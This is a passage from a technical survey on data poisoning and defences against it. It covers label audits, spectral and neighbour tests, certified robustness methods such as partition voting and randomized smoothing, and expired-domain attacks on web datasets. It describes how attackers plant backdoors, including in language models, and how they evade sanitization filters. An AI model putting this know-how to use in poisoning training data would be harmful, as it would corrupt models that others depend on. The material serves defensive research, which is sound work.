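For the biographies, the rules did far better than 250 correct labels, and WeaSEL came within four points of a classifier trained on more than 12,000 correct labels. The advantage was smaller for product reviews, where a majority vote of 175 rules did only as well as 500 correct labels. Nobody had poisoned these rules, so the results show that ordinary errors can average out but don't show whether an attacker's would.

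Flipped labels are also easier to repair when they share a source. In the earlier example, the engineer can switch off the reversed rule, recompute the labels and retrain. Finding 20,000 unrelated flips by random inspection would mean checking most of the dataset. Switching off the rule leaves up to 20,000 documents unlabelled, unless other rules cover them.

If the system has kept each rule's votes, an engineer can trace a bad label to the rules that voted for it. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (2022) goes further and measures the effect of a single rule's vote on a single example. An engineer may also be able to repair a bad rule instead of discarding it. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) uses a small number of correctly labelled examples to work out which rules to change and how.

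Trusted records can also correct many labels at once. VirusTotal (2015) fixed more than 6,000 false positives in a week using Microsoft's records of its own software. Attacks may not have caused those errors, but the same records would help correct the labels of harmless files that someone had falsely reported as malicious.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem. The reversed rule is easy to spot, because about 45 of any 50 labels checked at random would be wrong. An attacker could instead add one keyword that changes 200 of the rule's 20,000 labels. A random check of 50 would miss them all about 60% of the time. Even if the check found one, it would not look suspicious, because the rule already gets about five in 50 wrong. Poisoned captions are even harder to deal with, because an attacker can spread them over many unrelated websites, so the engineer has no single source to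 switch off.

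## Can wrong labels be found before training?

A label audit can find many wrong labels before training, but it rarely finds them all and usually flags some correct ones too. A person can easily spot a clear picture of a truck labelled "car", but can't check every picture in a large dataset. Software can, but it has no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it flags those that don't fit the rest of the data.

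### How many labels to check by hand

Suppose a share $p$ of the labels is wrong and a reviewer checks $m$ of them at random. The chance that all $m$ are correct is $(1-p)^m$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong label, this has to fall to 5%, which gives

$$m=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. At a poison share of 0.5%, the reviewer needs about 600 checks, however large the dataset is. A reviewer who finds no errors in 600 checks can be fairly confident that the share is below 0.5%, but in a dataset of a million examples that still leaves room for almost 5,000 wrong labels.

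Sampling each class separately can take far fewer checks than sampling the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples in ten classes, and all 50 wrong labels are in a rare class of 250. Wrong labels make up 20% of that class, so about 15 checks are enough to find one. A reviewer who doesn't know which class is poisoned can check 15 examples from each, or 150 in total instead of 600. The saving depends on the poisoned class being small. If it had 1,000 examples, wrong labels would make up 5% of it, and the reviewer would need 60 checks per class, or 600 again.

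This works less well when the attacker moves examples from a rare class into a common one. In the traffic-sound study, the mislabelled trucks were among thousands of cars, so a reviewer would have to check several hundred "car" recordings to be reasonably sure of finding a mislabelled truck.

People also make mistakes when they review labels. In *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), human inspectors caught 91.67% of the examples with flipped labels but also flagged 9.13% of the clean ones. At those rates, someone who inspected all 10,000 examples would flag about 46 of the 50 wrong labels, along with more than 900 correct ones. The inspectors did much worse when the attacker had altered the pictures and left the labels correct, missing over 86% of the poisoned examples, according to *SAGE*.

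### Ordinary mistakes can hide an attack

A wrong label is evidence of an attack only if wrong labels are otherwise rare. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a review of all 400,000 scanned pages in a widely used dataset for classifying documents. Over about two years, seven student volunteers found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

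With that many errors, a reviewer will usually find one within 30 random checks whether or not anyone has attacked the data. An attack on another 0.5% of the labels would raise the error rate from 10.5% to 11%. Even a reviewer who knew the usual rate exactly would need about 14,000 random checks to measure the new rate to within half a percentage point.

The errors also followed patterns that an attacker could copy. The project found 3,253 memos labelled as letters, 84% of the "letter" pages that the team could move to another class. An attacker who relabelled another 100 memos as letters would increase the number of mislabelled memos by only 3%, and the new errors would look like the old ones.

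### Comparing an example with its neighbours

The simplest algorithms assume that similar examples should have the same label. They first turn each example into a list of numbers, called its features, so that they can measure similarity. For each example, they find the $k$ most similar others and calculate the share of these neighbours with a different label:

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf{1}[\tilde y_j\ne\tilde y_i],$$

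where $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours, $\tilde y_i$ is the recorded label, and the term in the sum is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. A high score makes the label suspicious.

For example, suppose the only feature is a vehicle's length. Four trucks are 8, 9, 10 and 11 metres long, and several cars are about 4 metres long. With $k=3$, each truck's neighbours are the other three trucks. The table shows what happens when an attacker relabels some trucks as cars.

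| Trucks relabelled "car" | Score of each relabelled truck | Score of each correctly labelled truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

The test easily finds a single flip. With two flips it can't distinguish the wrong labels from the right ones, and with three it flags the only correct label. A larger $k$ would help if there were more correctly labelled trucks nearby.

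Paudice and colleagues use this idea to correct labels. If a large enough share of an example's neighbours have the same label, their method gives the example that label. They tested it on three small datasets with a linear classifier, after flipping 20% of the training labels to do as much damage as possible. The flips multiplied the classifier's error by between 2.8 and 6 without the defence, but with it the error was close to that of a classifier trained on clean data. The test suited the defence because the most damaging flips tend to be far from the decision boundary, where nearly all the neighbours have the correct label. On unpoisoned data the method slightly increased the error, probably because it changed some correct labels where the classes overlap.

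*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* adds a second check for such cases. It trains a classifier on the examples whose labels agree with their neighbours' labels, then accepts a suspicious label if this classifier also predicts it.

### Comparing an example with class averages

Another test compares each example with the average features of each class, known as the class's prototype. If $f_i$ is the example's features and $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, both scaled to length 1, the score is

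$$p(i)=\max_c\,(f_i\cdot\mu_c)-f_i\cdot\mu_{\tilde y_i}.$$

The dot product measures similarity. If a picture labelled "car" has a similarity of 0.5 to the car prototype and 0.8 to the truck prototype, its score is 0.3. If the labelled class is the best match, the score is 0.

A few flipped labels barely move the prototype, or average, of a large class, but many can pull it towards the mislabelled examples that the defender is trying to find. Dey and Islam reduce this effect by calculating each class's prototype, dropping the 20% of examples furthest from it, and recalculating it from the rest.

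### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) looks for examples where a classifier confidently predicts a class other than the given label. It splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others, so that the predictions don't rely on memorised labels. It also sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the classifier gives that class on examples labelled with it.

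Suppose the threshold is 90% for cars and 40% for trucks, because the classifier rarely gives trucks a high probability. The classifier gives a recording labelled "car" a 55% probability of being a car and a 45% probability of being a truck. Only the truck probability reaches its threshold, so the method counts the recording as a mislabelled truck, even though the classifier rated "car" as more likely. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method chooses the one with the highest probability. Counting these cases for every pair of classes gives an estimate of how many examples of each class are labelled as each other class. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet were labelled "projectile".

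Like Gold Loss Correction, the method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. It also needs a classifier that has learned mostly correct labels. Larson and Leach tried it on 40,000 of their reviewed pages, where 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. They ran it with the predictions of each of 11 models, and it found between 10.5% and 22.8% of these labels, with the fewest found using the most accurate model.

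They explain that the errors were frequent and followed consistent patterns, so the models learned to make them too. If a model has learned to classify certain memos as letters, its predictions will match the wrong label "letter" and won't reveal the error.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* found no single method that was best in every test. The most reliable one averaged a network's predictions over the whole of training, then compared the recorded label's score with the highest score among the other labels. This can work even though the network trains on the labels being checked, because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions.

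### Spectral methods

Spectral methods look for an unusual group within each class. Each example is a point in a network's internal representation, and poisoned examples may cluster some distance from the rest of their class, which increases the class's variation in that direction. These methods find the direction in which the class varies most and flag the examples furthest along it.

If a share $a$ of the class is poisoned and the centres of the clean and poisoned clouds are a distance $D$ apart, the poison adds about $a(1-a)D^2$ to the variance along the line between them. With 20% of the class poisoned, the added variance equals the variance within a single cloud when $D$ is 2.5 standard deviations. With 1% poisoned, $D$ has to be about 10 standard deviations, so small attacks are harder to detect.

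SPECTRE, a more advanced version, estimates the normal shape of each class in a way that outliers can't easily distort. It then rescales the data so that normal variation is the same in every direction, which makes an unusual direction stand out. Activation clustering, a related method, splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious.

A method designed for one attack can do worse than chance against another. Zeng and colleagues used several methods to select clean pictures from a dataset with flipped labels. A random selection would have been 83.3% clean. Choosing the pictures closest to their class average gave 92%, a spectral method gave 82.7%, and a method based on the loss gave 69.0%. The loss-based method was designed for backdoors, where poisoned examples often have an unusually low loss. It probably did badly here because flipped examples tend to have a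 high loss.

### Why the poisoned model's features mislead

All these methods need features, and many defences take them from a network trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam showed how much the source of the features matters by running the same neighbour test on different features. They used FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only labels, to flip 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 so that a classifier would mistake dogs with the trigger for cats. All but one of the flipped pictures got the label "cat", so mislabelled pictures made up 3% of the dataset but about 23% of the pictures labelled "cat".

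They measured detection by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Source of the features | AUROC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public encoder trained on unlabelled web pictures | 0.967 |
| Same type of network as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

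The first network had learned to fit the wrong labels, which moved the mislabelled dogs towards the cats in its internal representation. Their neighbours there were cats, so their labels looked right. DINOv2 was used without further training and never saw the dataset's labels. The third row is only a control, since a defender with correct labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that the problem came from training on poisoned labels, not from using a supervised network.

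The poisoned network's loss on each label was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.757. But using it to catch 90% of the wrong labels would have meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled pictures.

### What the audit cost, and what it missed

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious pictures, trained the network again and tested the backdoor. They compared a prototype audit on DINOv2 features with SPECTRE, the defence FLIP's creators had recommended. They averaged the results over three training runs.

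| Attack and defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

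SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the prototype audit deleted about 6% of the dataset and did better in both tests. To catch at least 90% of the flips in the truck attack, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled pictures and the prototype audit only 69. The gap is smaller if the defender knows which class the attacker is targeting. In the dog attack, SPECTRE could then catch 83% of the flips while deleting 1,739 correctly labelled pictures, compared with 90% and 2,082 for the prototype audit.

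The audit is also quick to run. Processing the pictures with DINOv2 took about 8% as long as training the network once, whereas SPECTRE requires a full training run before it can start.

Better features made activation clustering worse. Its AUROC within the "cat" class fell from 0.903 on the poisoned network's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method depends on the network having learned to separate the poisoned pictures from the rest, which DINOv2 wasn't trained to do. Frozen features help methods that compare an example with its label, which activation clustering doesn't do.

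The prototype audit removed the truck backdoor completely. In the other three attacks (dog to cat, cat to dog and car to truck), the backdoor still worked on about a quarter of the test pictures. For dogs and cats, ordinary misclassification accounts for a small part of this, since a network trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

To explain the difference, Dey and Islam counted the pictures that an attacker could relabel without most of their neighbours having a different label from the new one. No trucks could be relabelled as deer under this condition, but 265 dogs could be relabelled as cats. The counts for the other two attacks were 72 and 82, yet almost the same share of the backdoor survived in all three attacks with counts above zero. A count of zero might mean that the audit will work, but they tested only one such pair.

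All these results come from one dataset, one type of network, one trigger and one number of flips. The dataset, CIFAR-10, also suits DINOv2, whose features allow 96.3% of the pictures to be classified correctly using only the labels of their nearest neighbours. The audit may do much worse on medical scans or factory parts, which look less like the pictures DINOv2 was trained on.

### Better detection scores and less safe models

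A higher detection score doesn't always lead to a safer model. In the dog attack, confident learning had a higher AUROC than the prototype audit (0.959 versus 0.951). But when Dey and Islam used each method to delete the same number of pictures, the backdoor succeeded 67.3% of the time after confident learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit. Confident learning also had the higher AUROC in the car attack.

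AUROC measures the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the top of it. An AUROC of 0.959 means that, on average, a wrong label ranks below about 4% of the 48,500 correct ones. That is about 2,000 pictures, more than the total number of flips. A method that puts many flips at the very top can therefore be more useful than one with a slightly higher AUROC.

Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals, in which a method found more flips but left the backdoor about three percentage points stronger. These are weaker evidence because results for the same defence varied by a similar amount between training runs. That variation is much too small to explain the gap between 67.3% and 25.7%.

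*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed that attackers can evade many filters if they know which one the defender uses.

### Starting from a few verified examples

A defender who has already confirmed some poisoned examples can search for others like them. *SAGE* starts with 22 verified pictures from CIFAR-10, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. It compares every other picture with these 22, using features from a network trained on a different dataset. The estimated probability that picture $i$ is poisoned is

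$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to verified picture $j$, $g_j$ is 1 if that picture is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes the picture if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all the clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts about 49 times as much as a clean one, and the result is 0.83. If the similarity to the poisoned examples is only 0.7, the result is 0.27 and the picture stays.

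The researchers tested SAGE on clean-label attacks, not flipped labels. Against three attacks that each aimed to change the prediction for one picture, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned examples on average and deleted between 1.5% and 2% of the dataset. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points in some tests, but fell by a similar amount with the other defences, so the deletions may not be the main cause.

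SAGE was less effective against four backdoors, which still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more. It also deleted roughly ten times as many clean pictures when the verified clean examples weren't spread evenly across the classes.

The hardest part may be finding the first two poisoned examples. At a poison share of 1%, a perfect inspector would need about 200 random checks on average. If inspectors miss 86% of clean-label poison, they would need more than 1,400. People recognise flipped labels much more easily, so a similar method might be more practical for finding those, but that would need testing.

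Mistakes in the verified set could also weaken detection, and SAGE's tests didn't include any. Zeng and colleagues tested a different detector that relies on 100 clean pictures. It found 99.95% of the poison when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. Their own method, Meta-Sift, tries to select a clean set automatically. It looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, since clean and poisoned examples tend to follow different patterns. In tests against a wide range of attacks, it selected only clean examples.

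### The cost to rare but correct examples

A filter based on the neighbour test can delete a whole rare class. Suppose the class has ten examples, all correctly labelled, and the test uses $k=20$. Each example has at most nine neighbours from its own class, so at least 11 of its 20 neighbours have a different label. A filter that deletes every example whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours will delete the entire class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear from the data in this way.

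*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) argues that missing a wrong label is often worse than deleting a correctly labelled example, especially in large datasets with many similar examples. The argument is reasonable for ordinary pictures of cars, because thousands of others can replace a deleted one. It is much weaker for a rare class, where each example may be the only one of its kind.

Deleting examples with suspected wrong labels may not help, even in a large dataset. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors to look for wrong labels among 870,514 apps. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps, less than 1% of the total, but deleting them lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.0003. Deleting more apps did more harm, and no deletion improved the result. The paper attributes this to useful information in the flagged apps.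 Wrong labels in the test set may also have hidden some of the benefit of deletion.

A defender can avoid some of this harm by having people review flagged examples instead of deleting them automatically. In the dog attack, the test flagged 2,728 pictures because most of their neighbours had a different label, and these included 67.7% of the flips. At ten seconds each, a person could review them in less than eight hours, compared with 139 hours for the whole dataset. But almost 500 wrong labels would remain among the pictures the test hadn't flagged.

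## Can a classifier be trained to withstand wrong labels that nobody finds?

A classifier can withstand a limited number of wrong labels, and some training methods come with a proof of how many. With one of these methods, half of the test images in CIFAR-10 provably keep their correct prediction after any 392 of the 50,000 training labels change. Other methods do well against the attacks researchers have tried, but nobody has proved how much poisoned data they can withstand.

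### Training against an opponent

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) train an SVM against a simulated opponent who keeps flipping labels. They call the method FLORAL. An SVM gives a new input $x$ the score

$$f(x)=\sum_j \lambda_j\,y_j\,K(x,x_j)+b,$$

where $y_j$ is the label of training example $x_j$ (+1 or −1), $K$ measures how similar the two inputs are, and $b$ is a constant. The weight $\lambda_j$ is zero for examples well inside their own class and large for those that hold the boundary in place. Each round of training has three steps:

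1. The opponent lists the examples with the largest weights and flips the labels of a random half of them.
2. The SVM takes one training step on the data with these flips.
3. The opponent sees the new weights, starts again from the original labels and chooses new flips.

Bal and colleagues tested FLORAL on the Moon dataset, which has 2,000 artificial points in two classes, and on 50,000 IMDB film reviews. For the reviews, both SVMs used features from the language model RoBERTa, and the "neural network" column gives results for RoBERTa itself. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test data at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

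| Dataset | Labels poisoned | Neural network | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Moon | 10% | 85.5% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Moon | 15% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| Moon | 20% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Moon | 25% | 64.7% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
| Reviews | 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Reviews | 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| Reviews | 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

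FLORAL clearly helped on the artificial data, where it beat an ordinary SVM by more than nine points at two of the poison levels. On the reviews, most of its advantage over RoBERTa came from using an SVM, and it beat an ordinary SVM by about half a point.

The opponent's flips also corrected 25% to 35% of the labels that were already wrong. This is probably because mislabelled examples are hard to fit, so they get large weights and the opponent picks them.

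Bal and colleagues argue that flipping high-weight examples does more harm than flipping those far from the boundary. The 2012 experiments on SVMs found nearly the opposite, so the attack FLORAL trains against may not be the most harmful one.

FLORAL comes with a proof that the SVM's weights settle at a stable point of the game if training starts close enough to it. The proof doesn't establish how many flipped labels the finished classifier can withstand, and Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL may do worse against other attacks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* warns that defences of this kind often rely on rules of thumb, which have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

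### Voting over separate parts of the data

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change unless more than a stated number of training examples are altered. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get one by splitting the training set into $k$ parts, training a separate classifier on each, and taking the most common prediction. They assign each example to a part based only on that example, so adding or removing one changes one part, one classifier and at most one vote.

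Suppose there are 100 parts, and 55 classifiers vote "truck", 34 vote "car" and 11 vote for other classes, so "truck" leads by 21. An attacker who controls one vote does the most damage by moving it from "truck" to "car", which reduces the lead by two. After ten such changes the vote is 45 to 44, and "truck" still wins. An eleventh change could reverse the result. In general, the certificate is half the lead, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead is reduced by one before it is halved.

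This argument works for any kind of classifier and any attacker, however clever. But training on the same part of the data must always give the same result, so Levine and Feizi fix the random choices and the order of the examples.

Editing an existing example can use up two of the ten changes, because the edited version may belong in a different part, in which case one part loses an example and another gains one. Levine and Feizi avoid this in a variant for label flips, which assigns examples to parts by their inputs alone. A flipped example then stays in the same part, so ten flips change at most ten votes.

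The variant also lets all the classifiers share features learned without labels from the whole training set, because the inputs can be trusted if the attacker can change only labels. This helps a lot when each part is small. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier has about 50 labelled pictures. These classifiers averaged 23.2% accuracy without the shared features and 75.8% with them.

The table shows results for the label-flip variant. Certified accuracy at a given number of flips is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and for which that many flips provably cannot change the result.

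| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

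A vote among $k$ classifiers cannot certify more than $k/2$ flips, so a defender who wants a larger guarantee needs to split the training data into more parts. Each classifier then has less data and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than two points and raised the guarantee from 25 flips to 392. Training all 1,000 classifiers takes about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting time spent on the shared features, and the training can run in parallel.

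The guarantee is much weaker when the attacker can also add or remove pictures. On CIFAR-10, the original method with 50 parts was 70.2% accurate and certified half the test pictures against nine additions or removals. With 1,000 parts it was 44.5% accurate, so it couldn't certify half the test pictures against any additions or removals.

These numbers are conservative in that they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of flips for every test picture, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. A prediction may also be uncertified even though an attacker couldn't change it.

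The guarantee also covers backdoors, because it applies to any input, including a picture with a trigger on it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that this assumes the trigger wouldn't fool the classifier without poisoning. But with 1,000 parts, the guarantee can cover at most 500 flipped labels, and the FLIP backdoor used 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

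The shared features are another weak point. An attacker who can add pictures might poison the encoder that produces these features, which could change every vote at once. The certificate for label flips doesn't cover this attack.

### Adding random flips on purpose

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certify predictions against wrong labels by adding random flips, with each training label flipped with probability $q$. The prediction for an input is the majority vote of the classifiers that would result from training on every possible set of flips, with each vote weighted by the probability of its set. If an attacker has already flipped a few labels, the random flips largely hide the difference, so the vote can shift only a little.

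With two classes, if the winning class has a share $p$ of the vote, the prediction provably stays the same for up to

$$r=\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

flips, rounded down. A 99% share certifies 19 flips when $q$ is 0.4, but none when $q$ is 0.1. More noise makes each percentage of the vote worth more, but it also makes a 99% share harder to reach. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same share.

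Nobody could train a classifier on every possible set of flips, and a random sample of them would not be enough, because by the formula, certifying 175 flips with $q$ at 0.12 requires the losing side's share to be below about $10^{-230}$. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate an upper limit on the losing share without sampling.

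On CIFAR-10, this method certified half the test pictures against 175 label flips, fewer than half as many flips as partition voting. On a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions, each with at most 23 flips, while the smoothed classifier was certifiably right on 81.3% of the pictures against 23 flips.

Certified accuracy can be misleading when there are only two classes. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about half the time, and no amount of poison can change it. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) reports more than 45% certified accuracy at telling handwritten ones from sevens with 2% of the training set poisoned. An older method gave no useful guarantee above 0.5% poisoning. The newer paper's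 attacker can alter the pictures and add other kinds of poison, which makes the problem harder, but 45% is still below what the constant classifier would score.

On the same two digits, Levine and Feizi used a specialised form of partition voting to certify 95.5% accuracy against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 46%. The result is unusually strong, probably because ones and sevens look so different that software can separate them without labels, and labels are then needed only to identify which group is which.

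### Exact certificates

Partition voting assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote, but it often takes many more. Suppose 11 classifiers vote 8 to 3. An attacker has to change three votes to reverse the result, so the standard certificate covers two flips. If each of the eight winning classifiers needs at least 30 flips in its own part of the training data before its vote changes, the attacker needs at least 90, and the certificate should cover 89.

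To use this, a defender must know how many flips each classifier can withstand. LabelCert, a 2025 method, was the first to calculate this number exactly for neural networks. It relies on the result that an extremely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like an SVM with a particular measure of similarity. But the calculation is NP-hard and works only for a few hundred training examples.

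*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* made exact certification fast enough for CIFAR-10. The method limits the SVM's weights so tightly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels are. Each label then adds a fixed amount to the score, so the ranking described earlier gives the exact answer. For a single network trained on all of CIFAR-10, the method could certify some correct predictions against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels.

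It also raises doubts about splitting the data into many parts. With one type of classifier, the median number of flips certified on CIFAR-10 was 219 with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Using small parts can reduce the resistance that a classifier gets from having plenty of data. But when the classifier's settings made it easy to sway, more parts gave better guarantees. The median of 219 is also lower than the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi had certified six years earlier, with a different classifier and a stricter definition of the median.

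The exact certificates strictly apply only to infinitely wide networks. A real network's output differs from the SVM's, though less so as the network gets wider, so for a network of ordinary size the result is approximate. Researchers have also extended certificates to other kinds of model. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers networks that classify items partly by the links between them, and its label-flip certificate works on large graphs.

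For linear classifiers, Gupta and colleagues calculated a lower bound as well as an upper bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. They split the training set into parts, found the fewest labels in each part that a linear classifier must get wrong if it gives the target the attacker's label, and added up these numbers. The lower bound averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets. On census data with about 80,000 training examples, it was zero for most test points but above 500 for 5%.

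Even a high limit does not certify a trained classifier. Suppose a linear classifier fits the original labels perfectly, and any classifier that gives the attacker's answer gets at least ten of them wrong. If one such classifier gets exactly ten wrong and the attacker flips five of those ten labels, it and the first classifier each get five labels wrong, and training could settle on either.

### The lethal dose conjecture

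Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on what any defence can achieve. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible learning method can reliably classify a given input. The conjecture is that with a training set of $N$ examples, no method can tolerate more than on the order of

$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned ones. Beyond that, an attacker who knows what clean data look like, and can add and remove examples, can reduce the prediction to a guess. If 500 examples are enough to learn the task, a dataset of 50,000 tolerates about 100 poisoned ones, multiplied by some constant that the conjecture doesn't specify.

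The intuition comes from sampling. If one example in every $n$ is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs $n$ examples to learn the task therefore no longer reliably gets a clean sample of that size.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified tasks:

- In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match $c$ groups to $c$ labels. It needs on the order of $c$ examples, and an attacker needs to poison about $1/c$ of the data.
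- In the hardest, there are $m$ unrelated inputs and the learner can only memorise the label of each. It needs on the order of $m$ examples to have a good chance of seeing the right one, and poisoning about $1/m$ of the data is enough to hide that label.
- They also proved it for classes that form round clouds of points, equally spread in every direction.

The conjecture applies to each input separately. A handwritten "1" is usually easier to learn than an "8", so it should also be harder to poison. By the same reasoning, an input from a rare class should be easy to poison, because a learner needs a large training set to get enough relevant examples.

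If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on partition voting by more than a constant factor, provided that the classifiers in the vote learn from as little data as possible. A defender can split $N$ examples into about $N/n$ parts, each just large enough to learn from, and the attacker then has to corrupt a sizeable share of the parts.

This suggests that finding learning methods that need less data is a practical way to make classifiers harder to poison. Wang and colleagues changed only how they randomly altered the pictures during training, so that each classifier learned more from its part of the data. This doubled the number of changes that partition voting could certify on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the German traffic signs, without reducing accuracy. The shared features in the label-flip variant probably help for the same reason.

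Conversely, a defence that beats partition voting by a wide margin should contain a learning method that needs less data. Wang and colleagues checked this with a defence based on nearest neighbours, which had done much better than partition voting in earlier tests. They extracted a learning method from it, and partition voting did about as well as that defence when it used this method.

The conjecture limits what the best defence can achieve, but ordinary training may not reach that limit. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with 250 poisoned documents however much clean text they added, even though $N/n$ grows with the amount of text.

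### What the guarantees count

A certificate gives the number of altered examples that a prediction can withstand, but not the number that an attacker altered. The defender has to get the second number from a source other than the classifier's output.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers, each trained on its own part of a clean dataset, vote 900 to 100 for "frog", which certifies the prediction against about 400 flips. An attacker flips one label in each of 600 parts and changes those 600 votes from "frog" to "truck". The vote is now 700 to 300 for "truck", with a certificate of about 200. That certificate is mathematically correct, since undoing any 200 of the flips might not bring back "frog". But a defender who believes that at most 200 labels have changed will trust a wrong answer.

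The guarantee compares the classifier with one trained on the same data without the attack. Both sets of data include the ordinary labelling mistakes, so these don't count towards the total. They can still make the vote closer and the certificate smaller.

The certificate also counts corrupted examples, while attackers often work through accounts or rules. The reversed labelling rule described earlier changed 20,000 labels with one edit. If those labels were spread over 1,000 parts, each part would contain about 20 wrong labels, so every vote could change. If the defender instead put all the labels from each rule into a single part, that edit could change only one vote, and the certificate would count corrupted rules instead of corrupted labels. To do this, the defender must know which rule produced each label.

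## Which provenance and curation practices reduce exposure?

Some practices completely block one way of poisoning a dataset, but none of them verifies that a label is correct. The two attacks that need the least access let a stranger put files into web datasets that other people later download and train on.

### Buying an address that a dataset still lists

Many large picture datasets are lists of web addresses where the pictures can be found. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with captions, because the pictures themselves would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. People who want to train on it download the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainers did. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses.

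In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of each dataset an attacker could take over by buying expired domains. They checked which expired domains were for sale, then ranked them by how many pictures each dollar would buy. The table shows some of the results, and the figures in its last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset and year | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
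|---|---|---|---|---|
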